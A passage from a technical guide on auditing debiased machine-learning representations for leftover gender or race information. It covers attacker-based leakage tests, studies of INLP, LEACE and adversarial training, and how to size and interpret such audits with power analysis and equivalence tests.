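Finally, the auditor compares the result with chance and with the same attack on the untreated representation. If the attackers cannot recover gender even from the untreated representation, their failure after debiasing is not evidence that debiasing removed it. The auditor can also use the comparison to calculate the share of leakage that remains. If an attacker's balanced accuracy falls from 0.80 before debiasing to 0.62 after it, and chance is 0.50, then 0.12 / 0.30, or 40%, of its advantage over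 chance remains.

### Why measured leakage is a lower bound

Write *b*(*f*) for the balanced accuracy of an attacker *f* over all applicants, and *b*\* for the highest value that any classifier could reach. The auditor chooses a family of attackers, such as linear classifiers, and training returns one member of that family, *f̂*. Then

*b*(*f̂*) ≤ max *b*(*f*) over the family ≤ *b*\*.

An auditor can miss leakage at either step. In the earlier example with the numbers *a* and *b*, the three values are 0.5 for a fitted logistic regression, 0.75 for the best linear rule and 1 for an attacker that multiplies the two numbers. An auditor who used only logistic regression would measure zero leakage, although the true leakage is 0.5, the largest possible value.

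The test can therefore show that an attribute leaks, but it cannot rule leakage out. If any attacker, however crude, beats chance by more than sampling error, the attribute is recoverable. If an attacker performs at chance, the information may be absent, or, as He and colleagues point out, the attacker may have failed to exploit it. Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness relative to a specific family of classifiers, and an auditor should likewise name the classifiers tested when reporting a null result. For example, an auditor could report that no tuned logistic regression, support vector machine or two-layer neural network exceeded 0.52, but could not conclude from this that all gender information had been removed.

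Since nobody knows *b*\* for real applicants, Cerrato and colleagues recommend also testing removal methods on data whose distributions are known in advance. They suggest data from particle physics, where researchers document in detail how the data arise.

### A training adversary at chance

Some early work on adversarial training reported only the training adversary's accuracy as evidence of removal. Elazar and Goldberg tested whether this evidence was enough. They trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while a training adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. Each data set had at least 160,000 training tweets and was balanced, so random guessing would be right half the time.

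After 50 passes through the training data, the sentiment network's adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. A new attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. The other networks showed the same pattern.

| Task and protected attribute | Attacker accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker accuracy after it | Share of leakage left |
|---|---|---|---|
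| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

Elazar and Goldberg describe these as the worst possible conditions for the attacker, because it trained on the tweets that the adversary had tried to clean. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy for race in the sentiment network rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

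They also checked whether the networks had removed all the information from the representations of their training tweets but failed to generalise to new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%, so some information remained even for the tweets used in adversarial training.

Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy in predicting race to 54.8%, but the network could not learn its main task with ten. For age, when the adversary had 5,000 hidden units instead of 300, the attacker's accuracy was 60.2%, slightly above the 59.4% it reached without adversarial training.

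To locate the leak, Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between a network trained without an adversary and one trained with five. Each network had word vectors and a recurrent part that combined them into a representation of the tweet. The attacker's accuracy was 67.8% when the recurrent part came from the network trained without an adversary and the word vectors came from the other, and 59.3% with the opposite combination. Most of the leakage therefore came from the recurrent part. The word vectors contributed too, possibly because rare words typical of one group received too few updates during training.

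These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small by current standards, and the race labels came from an automatic method based partly on the words in the tweets, which made race unusually easy to infer from text. But developers still use adversarial training, and the advice to check it with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data, applies to networks of any size.

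### Word embeddings without a gender direction

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two sets of debiased word embeddings, which represent single words rather than people or documents. Bolukbasi and colleagues produced one set in 2016 by removing each neutral word's component along a gender direction, which they computed from pairs such as "he" and "she". Zhao and colleagues trained the other in 2018 so that gender information would collect in the last number of each vector, which users could drop.

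Both teams had measured success by the direction they had set out to remove. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he" by that measure, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" because debiasing had barely changed the distances between neutral words.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters by similarity, without gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of words in the first set and 85.6% in the second, compared with 99.9% and 100% before debiasing.

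They then trained a support vector machine on 1,000 strongly associated words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its Gaussian kernel let it draw curved boundaries between groups. Debiasing reduced its accuracy from 98.25% to 88.88% on the first set of embeddings and from 98.65% to 96.53% on the second. About 81% of the leakage remained in the first set and 96% in the second.

This experiment labelled words by the original gender direction and used only the most extreme ones, so the accuracies do not describe an average word. But Gonen and Goldberg also examined a list of professions that they had not selected for extremity. For each profession, they counted how many of the nearest words had male associations. After debiasing, this count still correlated with the profession's original bias at 0.606 in the first set, down from 0.747, and at 0.792 in the second, down from 0.820.

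### Linear and nonlinear attackers on the same vectors

Later erasers no longer depended on a hand-picked gender direction, but most still removed only what a linear classifier could find. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) applied four erasers to the same word embeddings and attacked each result with two support vector machines, one linear and one with a Gaussian kernel. KCE is a kernel version of the linear eraser RLACE.

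| Eraser | Linear attacker | Nonlinear attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.03% | 94.42% |
| RLACE | 53.80% | 92.53% |
| KCE | 60.01% | 96.20% |
| IGBP | 56.56% | 69.89% |

With only the linear attacker, INLP looks slightly better than IGBP. The nonlinear attacker reverses that ranking by 25 percentage points.

IGBP, short for iterative gradient-based projection, is the method that Iskander and colleagues propose. Like INLP, it works in rounds, but it trains a small neural network in each one. If *f*(*x*) is the network's score for a representation *x*, with zero meaning undecided, and ∇*f*(*x*) is the direction in which the score rises fastest, the method replaces *x* with

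*x* − *f*(*x*) ∇*f*(*x*) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖².

This moves *x* approximately to the nearest point on the network's decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the formula is exactly the projection that INLP uses.

Akbari and colleagues explain why KCE can leak even though it targets nonlinear information. Erasers of this type map the representation into a larger space of nonlinear features and erase linearly within it, so they protect only against attackers that are linear in those features. An attacker that uses a different kernel or combines the features nonlinearly can still recover the attribute.

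Iskander and colleagues repeated the comparison on the biographies in Bias in Bios, using a neural network with two hidden layers as the attacker. Its accuracy in predicting gender was 99.3% on untreated BERT representations, 95.8% after INLP and 69.7% after IGBP. Even 69.7% is well above the 53.7% from always guessing "man".

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open. Since then, the two 2026 methods that penalise statistical dependence directly, Obliviator and the reconstruction method of Simai and colleagues, have brought the performance of nonlinear attackers much closer to chance, though they also lose some other information.

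How much task accuracy is lost with Obliviator depends on the language model. Akbari and colleagues found that when Obliviator could use the profession labels, it brought gender accuracy on DeepSeek's biography representations close to the guessing rate with only a mild loss in profession accuracy. On GPT-2's representations, two older nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, reduced profession accuracy nearly to the guessing rate. An auditor therefore needs to measure task accuracy alongside leakage, because an eraser can pass a leakage test by destroying all the information in the representations.

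### Automated attackers on eight methods

Researchers who test their own methods may try only a few attackers and tune them lightly. Cerrato and colleagues instead used automated machine learning (AutoML), which searches over preprocessing steps, model types and settings, to test eight debiasing methods on six data sets covering income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. They trained each method at eleven settings of γ, the weight on removal, and on fifteen random splits of each data set.

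The experiment took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 AutoML fits, but ran in about a week on four computers without graphics processors. At least for tabular data, the computation required is a poor reason to test a single release with only one or two attackers.

BinaryMI, DetBinaryMI, VFAE and ICVAE round their representations or add noise to them. The AutoML attackers approached chance on all four as γ rose. The attackers stayed well above chance at many or all settings on the other four methods, DebiasClassifier, NVP, LFR and Deep Domain Confusion. DebiasClassifier uses the same kind of adversarial training that Elazar and Goldberg tested. It leaked even on COMPAS, the data set on reoffending, where its decisions were mostly fair.

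DetBinaryMI, which keeps BinaryMI's rounding but removes its random sampling, was designed to separate the effects of noise and rounding. Attackers approached chance on it too, so noise was not necessary for their failure.

Cerrato and colleagues think the results confirm their theorem that one-to-one networks cannot remove information. The experiment only partly supports this, because a version of DebiasClassifier with ReLU, to which the theorem does not apply, also failed to remove the information consistently. They tuned each method's other settings for task accuracy with γ at zero, so some methods might have removed more information with settings chosen for removal. The finding for LFR concerns one software version, which returned continuous, non-random values, although the original method appears to assign people to prototypes at random.

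### Replacing the most predictive numbers

A linear attacker is sometimes enough to refute a claim, as with SFID. This method trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the attribute from a representation of 512 numbers. It then replaces each of the 100 numbers the forest relies on most with that number's average among people whose attribute the forest was unsure about.

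*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* reports that logistic regression predicted gender from face photographs with 94.66% accuracy before the replacement and 94.04% after it. Guessing would give 50%, so almost 99% of the leakage, measured as accuracy above chance, remained. When the method targeted race, accuracy for race fell from 71.44% to 70.86%, and when it targeted age, accuracy for age fell from 60.23% to 59.61%.

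The same experiments suggest why the leakage remains. Of the 100 numbers that SFID selected for gender, 37 were also among the 100 it selected for race, so the two attributes are not stored in separate places. When the researchers repeated the selection for gender on a second set of photographs, only 40 of the 100 numbers were the same. The remaining 412 numbers evidently contained nearly all the information that a linear classifier needs.

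The researchers' own method, SPD, uses INLP to find whole directions and removes those instead. With ten directions removed, accuracy at predicting gender fell to 59.25%. But they tested this only with logistic regression, the same kind of classifier that had chosen the directions. INLP left a nonlinear attacker at 94% accuracy on word embeddings, so their result supports a claim only about linear attackers.

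Removing more directions also affected other attributes. Removing ten directions chosen for race lowered accuracy for race to 19.13%, but it also lowered accuracy for gender from 94.66% to 68.32%.

### When a probe guides the removal

Such side effects can arise even when the attribute and the useful information occupy separate parts of a representation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for methods that use a classifier to decide what to remove. The classifier learns whatever separates the groups best, which may include information other than the attribute.

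In the following example, one number encodes gender and another encodes skill. The gender number is positive for women and negative for men, so a classifier can identify everyone's gender from that number alone. The last column shows the skill number after one round of INLP.

| Applicant | Gender number | Skill number | Skill number after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
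| Man 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Man 2 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

Kumar and colleagues analyse classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained long enough. A boundary based on gender alone has a margin of 1, because Woman 1 and Man 1 lie close to it. Their skill numbers happen to match their genders, so giving skill the same weight as gender widens the margin to 1.41.

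INLP therefore removes the sum of the two numbers instead of the gender number. Woman 1 and Man 2 are equally skilled, but their skill numbers are now 0 and 2. A scoring model that used only the skill number, and was fair before, now favours men. A second round would delete everything, because only one dimension is left.

LEACE, which uses averages and covariances instead of a trained classifier, avoids the problem here. If the four types of applicant are equally common, it leaves the skill number unchanged and replaces the gender number with the negative of the skill number, which reveals nothing about gender. This would not hold if skill and gender were correlated among applicants.

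Kumar and colleagues also tested INLP on classifiers that they had trained on data with only one value of the unwanted attribute, so the attribute could not help the classifiers with the task. A sound removal method should not have reduced their accuracy. In one test, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted attribute was the presence of negation words. Accuracy fell to chance whenever the attribute and the task were correlated. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%.

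Stopping earlier did not reliably help. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the unwanted attribute. At one level of correlation, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing only the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before INLP.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, in adversarial training, a network that still uses the attribute can score exactly as well against the adversary as one that has dropped it, while doing better on the main task. Training can then favour the network that still uses the attribute. In one experiment, adversarial training even made a classifier start relying on an attribute it had not used before.

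Later work addresses some of these criticisms. Iskander and colleagues point out that IGBP, unlike INLP, does not reduce the number of dimensions in each round. On the biographies, the accuracy of predicting professions with BERT was 79.9% before erasure, 75.7% after INLP and 78.8% after IGBP. But IGBP still uses a trained classifier to determine what to remove, and Kumar and colleagues conjecture that all such methods can fail in similar ways.

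*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents SPLINCE, an eraser that keeps linear guardedness and also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. According to the paper, several earlier alternatives kept more task information only by giving up linear guardedness. It also reports that, for an attribute with two values, a linear model retrained to its optimum without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. SPLINCE can therefore help an employer that keeps its model fixed or retrains it with such a penalty, but it won't help every employer that trains a new model.

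Kumar and colleagues also object to Elazar and Goldberg's reading of leakage as a failure of removal, because a network can encode an attribute without using it. They propose a spuriousness score to measure use. It compares the audited classifier with one known not to use the attribute, based on their accuracy for people who go against the usual correlation, such as women in a mostly male profession. If the audited classifier is right for 60% of these people and the other is right for 80%, the score is |1 − 0.60 / 0.80| = 0.25.

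The objection is fair if the claim is about one finished classifier. It is weaker when a vendor releases representations for others to build on, because a later model may use information that the first one did not use.

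## How much data a leakage test needs before a null result counts

If an attacker does no better than chance, the representation may be clean or the test may be weak. Trying several attackers strengthens the test, and so does including more people. In one check by Simai and colleagues, three additional classifiers predicted gender from erased representations of biographies 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender would. Whether gaps this small show leakage or chance variation depends on how many people the test included.

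### How far scores scatter by chance

Even if a representation contains nothing about gender, an attacker's AUROC on new applicants will rarely be exactly 0.5. With n₊ women and n₋ men in the test group, its standard deviation around 0.5 is

σ₀ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)].

The AUROC depends only on how the attacker ranks people. If the scores are independent of gender, every ordering of women and men is equally likely, and the formula follows from counting those orderings. The formula is exact if the attacker was trained on other people and no two people get the same score.

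With 50 women and 50 men, the standard deviation σ₀ is √(101 / 30,000), or about 0.058. At the 5% level, an auditor reports leakage only if the attacker's score is above a threshold that an uninformative attacker would exceed one time in 20. That threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5, or about 0.595, and the auditor can't distinguish lower scores from chance.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects leakage of a given size. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.56, the value for a single feature whose average differs between men and women by a fifth of a standard deviation. With 50 people per group, the test detects this leakage about one time in four. With 1,000 per group, the detection threshold falls to 0.521 and the test almost always detects it.

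### When only some inputs carry evidence

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who uses a linear probe to test one language model for gender information on three sets of text. On sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probe has an AUROC of 1.0. On realistic text, where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, it gets 0.70. On 100 sentences with even fewer mentions, it gets 0.55, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

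Their theory explains such differences with two quantities. The first, α, is the share of inputs that carry demographic evidence. The second, *s*, is the distance between the two groups' average representations among those inputs, measured in standard deviations along the direction that best separates the groups. The remaining inputs carry no evidence and lie, on average, halfway between the groups.

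To calculate the AUROC, pick a random woman and a random man. With probability α², both inputs carry evidence, and the best probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(*s*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one does. The distance is then *s*/2, and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(*s*/(2√2)). Otherwise the ranking is a coin flip. The best possible AUROC is therefore

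α² Φ(*s*/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

For weak signals, this exceeds 0.5 by about α*s*/(2√π). Comparing that excess with σ₀ for two equally large groups gives the number of test cases an audit needs:

n ≈ (2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (*s*α))².

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The table uses *s* = 0.5.

| Share of inputs with evidence (α) | Best possible AUROC | Test cases needed |
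|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.638 | about 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.542 | about 1,150 |
| 0.1 | 0.514 | about 10,400 |

The test group of 2,000 applicants in the earlier audit plan would be large enough if 30% of résumés contained evidence of gender, but far too small if only 10% did.

These numbers exclude the people whose data is used to train the attacker, and they assume that the attacker finds the best direction. In simulations, Hai and Li's trained probes needed an α about 2 to 2.5 times as high as the theory predicts for the same sample size. Since n depends on the square of α, an auditor with a fixed α might need four to six times as many cases.

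Hai and Li recommend that the auditor choose, before the test, the smallest *s* that matters. If the sample is too small to detect it, the auditor should report that the audit was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

### Tests on six language models

Hai and Li tested the theory on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT and on Qwen2.5-7B, for gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker such as "man" or "woman". They also wrote 680 neutral sentences about a "person" or "individual" and gave them random group labels.

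On the marked sentences alone, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute, even though *s* ranged from about 8 to 40. A perfect score on such pairs is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model encodes an attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences had markers, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the theoretical maximum of about 0.755.

They then measured *s* once for each combination, on marked sentences only, and used it to predict the AUROC at nine values of α. The average error for a combination was typically 0.015 and at most 0.048.

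This is good evidence about α but weaker evidence about *s*, because every model had an *s* above about 6.6, where *s* hardly affects the prediction. Paraphrasing the sentences roughly halved *s*, but the lowest value was still 2.8. Hai and Li used only simulations to check the weaker signals that a debiasing step might leave, and in those the formula was accurate to within 0.006.

They also ran their whole procedure on random noise to see how often it reported a signal that was not there. The procedure repeated cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test group, with five different random splits. An earlier version of their analysis treated the five results as independent and divided σ₀ by √5. The results were not independent, because all five splits reused the same sentences, and that version reported a signal in 22% to 37% of trials at a nominal 5% level.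 The 37% came from a deliberately flawed set-up with duplicated data, and the highest rate without duplicates was 32%.

With the full σ₀, the rate was still 7% to 11% in the sound set-ups. Cross-validation makes scores more variable because the labels used to test one probe are also used to train the others. Hai and Li therefore multiply σ₀ by 1.4, which lowered the rate to between 1.7% and 4.1%. This correction nearly doubles the required sample, from 1,150 to about 2,260 in the example with α = 0.3. It is unnecessary when the probe is tested on a single separate group.

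Running many tests also increases the amount of data needed. With 24 uncorrected tests on noise, the chance of at least one false positive was 83% to 95%. Dividing the 5% significance level by 24 solves this but more than doubles the number of cases needed for 80% power.

### Applying the theory to debiased representations

None of the six models had been debiased, and the theory's assumptions are least secure after debiasing. Hai and Li assume that the inputs with evidence form two bell-shaped clusters that differ only in their averages. LEACE removes exactly that difference, so *s* is zero on the data used to fit it. The theory then predicts that every attacker, even a nonlinear one, performs at chance. But the averages are also equal in the earlier example with *a* and *b*, where an attacker can identify everyone's gender by multiplying the two numbers. The formula for n therefore covers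 differences in averages that remain among new applicants, but not nonlinear information.

Auditors of debiased representations should not follow Hai and Li's advice against using nonlinear probes to strengthen a weak audit. In their tests with 300 sentences, a linear probe detected the attribute in 69 of 72 settings, a small neural network in 53 and a support vector machine in 46. But these models were untreated and encoded the attributes in a form that a linear probe could read. After erasure, nonlinear information may be all that is left. The results do suggest that nonlinear probes need more data, so their failure to detect an attribute with 300 sentences is weak evidence that it was removed.

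The assumption that the other inputs carry no evidence is also doubtful. Hai and Li applied probes trained on the marked sentences to neutral sentences about occupations. The probes separated mostly male from mostly female occupations with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. Counting explicit markers can therefore underestimate α. In résumés without names, explicit markers may be rare while words such as *Fachkraft* still reveal gender.

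An auditor who cannot estimate α or *s* can calculate the sample size from the smallest AUROC worth detecting. For groups of equal size, Hai and Li's formula becomes n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3(AUROC − 0.5)²), which gives about 820 test cases for an AUROC of 0.55. To measure the power of the actual attackers, the auditor can also add a small, known gender difference to the representations and count how often the attackers detect it.

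### Checking that a positive result is genuine

More data and more flexible attackers increase power, but they also let an attacker memorise more of its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for memorisation. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label.

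Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. With ten hidden units, the network still reached 97.2% on parts of speech, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

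In the hiring example, a control could give each applicant a random gender that stays the same across all their résumés. An attacker that predicts these random labels on the test group is recognising people. Keeping each person's résumés in one group prevents this, but test and training résumés may still share a template or a job. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this control to such shared features. It probes a language model's internal states at different points in a chain of reasoning, and one of its controls gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position.

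Control tasks can mislead when the representation makes the random labels easy to look up. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method, which probes a language model through prompts, reached 74.48% on a control task. Ranked by selectivity, the method would have been the worst probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to investigate a positive result, but it doesn't prove the result false.

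Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to predict the labels. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs to transmit. Sending a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that label.

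In the online version of this method, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, and retrain it on everything sent so far. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, half of them women. Without a probe, the gender labels take 1,000 bits. If the first 100 labels take 1 bit each, the next 300 take 0.8 and the last 600 take 0.5, the total is 640 bits, a compression of 1,000 / 640, or about 1.56. An attribute that a probe can learn from few examples gives a higher compression than one that needs many, even if the final accuracy is the same.

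A probe on ELMo's lowest layer was 96.3% accurate on Hewitt and Liang's control task and 93.7% accurate on part-of-speech tagging. But the control labels had a description length of 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the part-of-speech labels. Across ten probe settings for this layer, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but description length was shorter for part-of-speech tagging in all ten.

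Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) applied the method to debiasing in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict professions from the biographies in Bias in Bios. Gender compression was 4.12 without debiasing and 1.70 when they removed names and gendered words from the training data.

Balancing the training data by dropping examples made the model's decisions look much fairer. The correlation between the gender gap in correct predictions for a profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.76 to 0.32. But compression remained at 3.57, and when Orgad and colleagues retrained only the final classification layer, the correlation rose back to 0.70. The compression score had indicated the remaining gender information before the retraining revealed it.

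Debiasing can even make information easier to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied models trained not to rely on the words that two sentences share when judging whether one follows from the other. Compression of this word overlap, which is higher when the overlap is easier to extract, rose from 3.2 in the ordinary model to as much as 4.9 in the debiased ones.

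Compression scores need a comparison because they do not show where the information came from. Orgad and colleagues measured a compression of 5.61 for a RoBERTa with random weights, which had learned nothing about gender. A compression near 1 also does not prove that the information is absent. Voita and Titov show that the saving in bits cannot, on average, exceed the mutual information between representations and labels, so a small saving may only mean that the probe was weak or had too little data.

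### Showing that leakage is below a stated margin

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, but never for it. An auditor who wants to claim that leakage is negligible needs an equivalence test. This test assumes that the true leakage is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance, such as an AUROC of 0.55. The auditor can conclude that leakage is below the margin only if the data contradict that assumption.

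A null result counts only if the upper confidence limit of the AUROC is below the margin. The table uses a one-sided 95% limit and takes σ₀ as the standard error, which is a good approximation when the AUROC is near 0.5.

| People per group | Measured AUROC | Significantly above 0.5? | Upper limit | Below 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | No | 0.595 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | No | 0.531 | Yes |
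| 1,000 | 0.54 | Yes | 0.561 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | Yes | 0.517 | Yes |

With 50 people per group, even an AUROC of exactly 0.50 cannot support a claim that leakage is absent. With 10,000 per group, an AUROC of 0.51 is significantly above chance but well below the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, uses equivalence tests because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect too small to matter would be statistically significant.

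An AUROC reliably below 0.5 also reveals the attribute, because reversing the attacker's guesses would make them better than chance. An auditor can guard against this by setting a margin on both sides of 0.5. *WitnessGym* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell artificial software bugs from real ones, claims equivalence to chance only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 0.45 and 0.55. In one additional analysis, the interval reached 0.5525, so the paper does not claim equivalence there.

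The choice of margin can decide the verdict. *Systemic Biomarkers Do Not Discriminate Psoriasis, Atopic Dermatitis and Their Coexistence* made 48 comparisons between patients and controls. With a margin equivalent to an AUROC of 0.555, 26 passed, compared with 38 at 0.574 and all 48 at 0.600. A vendor that saw the results first could choose a margin that its product meets. If nobody fixed a margin beforehand, the auditor can still report the upper limit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible.

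*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases the margin on the smallest effect of interest. In the hiring example, this could be a demographic parity gap of five percentage points, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.525 for the best attacker. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the matching AUROC is about 0.535. Showing that an attacker is below this margin with 80% power takes about 1,650 test cases, even if its true AUROC is 0.5. An AUROC margin of 0.51 would take about 20,600. Either result would cover only the attackers tested, and a limit for all attackers needs a different kind of proof.

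A larger test group also cannot remove the variation between training runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined an experiment in which two training methods had AUROCs within 0.006 of each other after two runs each. With a margin of 0.01, the experiment had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence, and it would have needed 12 runs per method for 80% power, even if the methods were identical. An audit of one frozen representation does not need repeated runs of the debiasing step, but one successful audit is not enough to support a vendor's claim that its method works every time it retrains the model.

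## Measuring leakage when the protected attribute is correlated with the task

An attacker can predict the protected attribute better than chance even when the debiasing step has not failed. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied for a job, and the employer hired 40% of the men and 20% of the women. Someone who knows only that an applicant got the job can guess "man" and be right two times in three. A representation that predicts hiring perfectly allows the same guess, so no debiasing step can prevent it without making the representation worse at predicting hiring.

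Imputation is inferring the protected attribute from the task label alone. Conditional leakage is the information about the protected attribute that the representation reveals among people who share a task label, such as gender among those hired. A leakage test that compares an attacker's performance only with chance does not separate imputation from conditional leakage.

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "fundamental leakage" for what the task label reveals about other attributes. In one set of face photographs, the label "attractive" had a correlation of −0.31 with "male", so a service that predicts only attractiveness reveals something about gender. The paper also proves that when task labels are uncertain, a representation cannot be very useful and also keep the leakage of every other attribute close to the fundamental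 level. In its experiments, when one attribute was suppressed, another still leaked. A vendor can therefore claim to have limited conditional leakage for a named attribute, but not that its representation contains nothing except the task.

### Comparing an attack with the task labels

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) provided an early baseline for imputation in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They trained a classifier to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from the photograph's labels alone, such as objects or the activity shown. Dataset leakage is this classifier's accuracy. With equal numbers of men and women, leakage was 67.7% on COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, and 68.3% on imSitu, which has labelled activities.

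They then measured model leakage, the accuracy with which a classifier predicts gender from a model's predictions instead of from the true labels. Because the model's predictions contain errors, they randomly flipped true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the predictions. On COCO, the classifier predicted gender with 60.5% accuracy from the flipped labels and 70.5% from the model's predictions. The predictions therefore carried gender information that the labels and random errors could not explain.

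Balancing the data did not help much. When Wang and colleagues selected photographs so that each object appeared about equally often with men and women, dataset leakage fell to 53.2%, but model leakage was still 63.2%. They suggest that models rely on features nobody labelled. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, and appear with women more often than with men, a model may predict cooking whenever it detects a child.

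In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) object that the difference between model and dataset leakage depends on the choice of attacker and does not account for the starting level. A rise from 0 to 0.05 counts the same as a rise from 0.90 to 0.95. They divide the difference by the sum of the two values, which gives 1 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second. Their measure improves the comparison between a model and its data, but it does not test whether a representation reveals gender among people with the same label.

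Researchers still use task labels as a baseline. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) trained a system to transmit face photographs so that the receiver could tell whether a person was smiling but not the person's gender. Their attacker guessed gender with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the best guess from the smiling label alone. They concluded that the representation revealed no more about gender than the task prediction did. But the attacker reached only 56.9% on a system with no privacy mechanism, so the same comparison would have led to the same conclusion about that system.

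### The imputation ceiling and conditional AUROC

He and colleagues show exactly what such a comparison can establish. Write *W* for the task label, with 1 for hired and 0 for rejected, and *S* for the protected attribute, with 1 for men and 0 for women. The association between them is

β = Pr[*W* = 1 | *S* = 1] − Pr[*W* = 1 | *S* = 0].

In the hiring example, β is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is the demographic parity gap of the employer's own past decisions. To find the AUROC of the label as a guess at gender, pick a random man and a random woman. The man got the job and the woman did not in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs. The two have the same label in 56% of pairs, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60. In general, the highest AUROC that anyone can reach from the label alone is the imputation ceiling,

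1/2 + |β|/2.

If a representation contains no information about gender among people with the same label, no attacker that uses it can exceed this ceiling. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but an AUROC below it does not rule it out, because an attacker may rank men and women correctly when they share a label and badly when they do not. Pairs of a man and a woman with the same label make up at most 1 − |β| of all man-woman pairs, so they hardly affect the overall AUROC when the association is strong.

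The conditional AUROC counts only the pairs that share a label. It is a weighted average of the AUROCs within each label:

AUROC_cond = Σ_w v_w · AUROC_w, with v_w = n_w1 n_w0 / Σ_u n_u1 n_u0.

Here n_w1 and n_w0 are the numbers of men and women with label *w*. Among 100 male and 100 female applicants, the 40 men and 20 women hired form 800 man-woman pairs, and the 60 men and 80 women rejected form 4,800. If an attacker's AUROC is 0.70 among the hired and 0.55 among the rejected, the conditional AUROC is (800 × 0.70 + 4,800 × 0.55) / 5,600, or about 0.57. This average greatly understates the leakage among those hired, so an auditor should also report the AUROC for each label.

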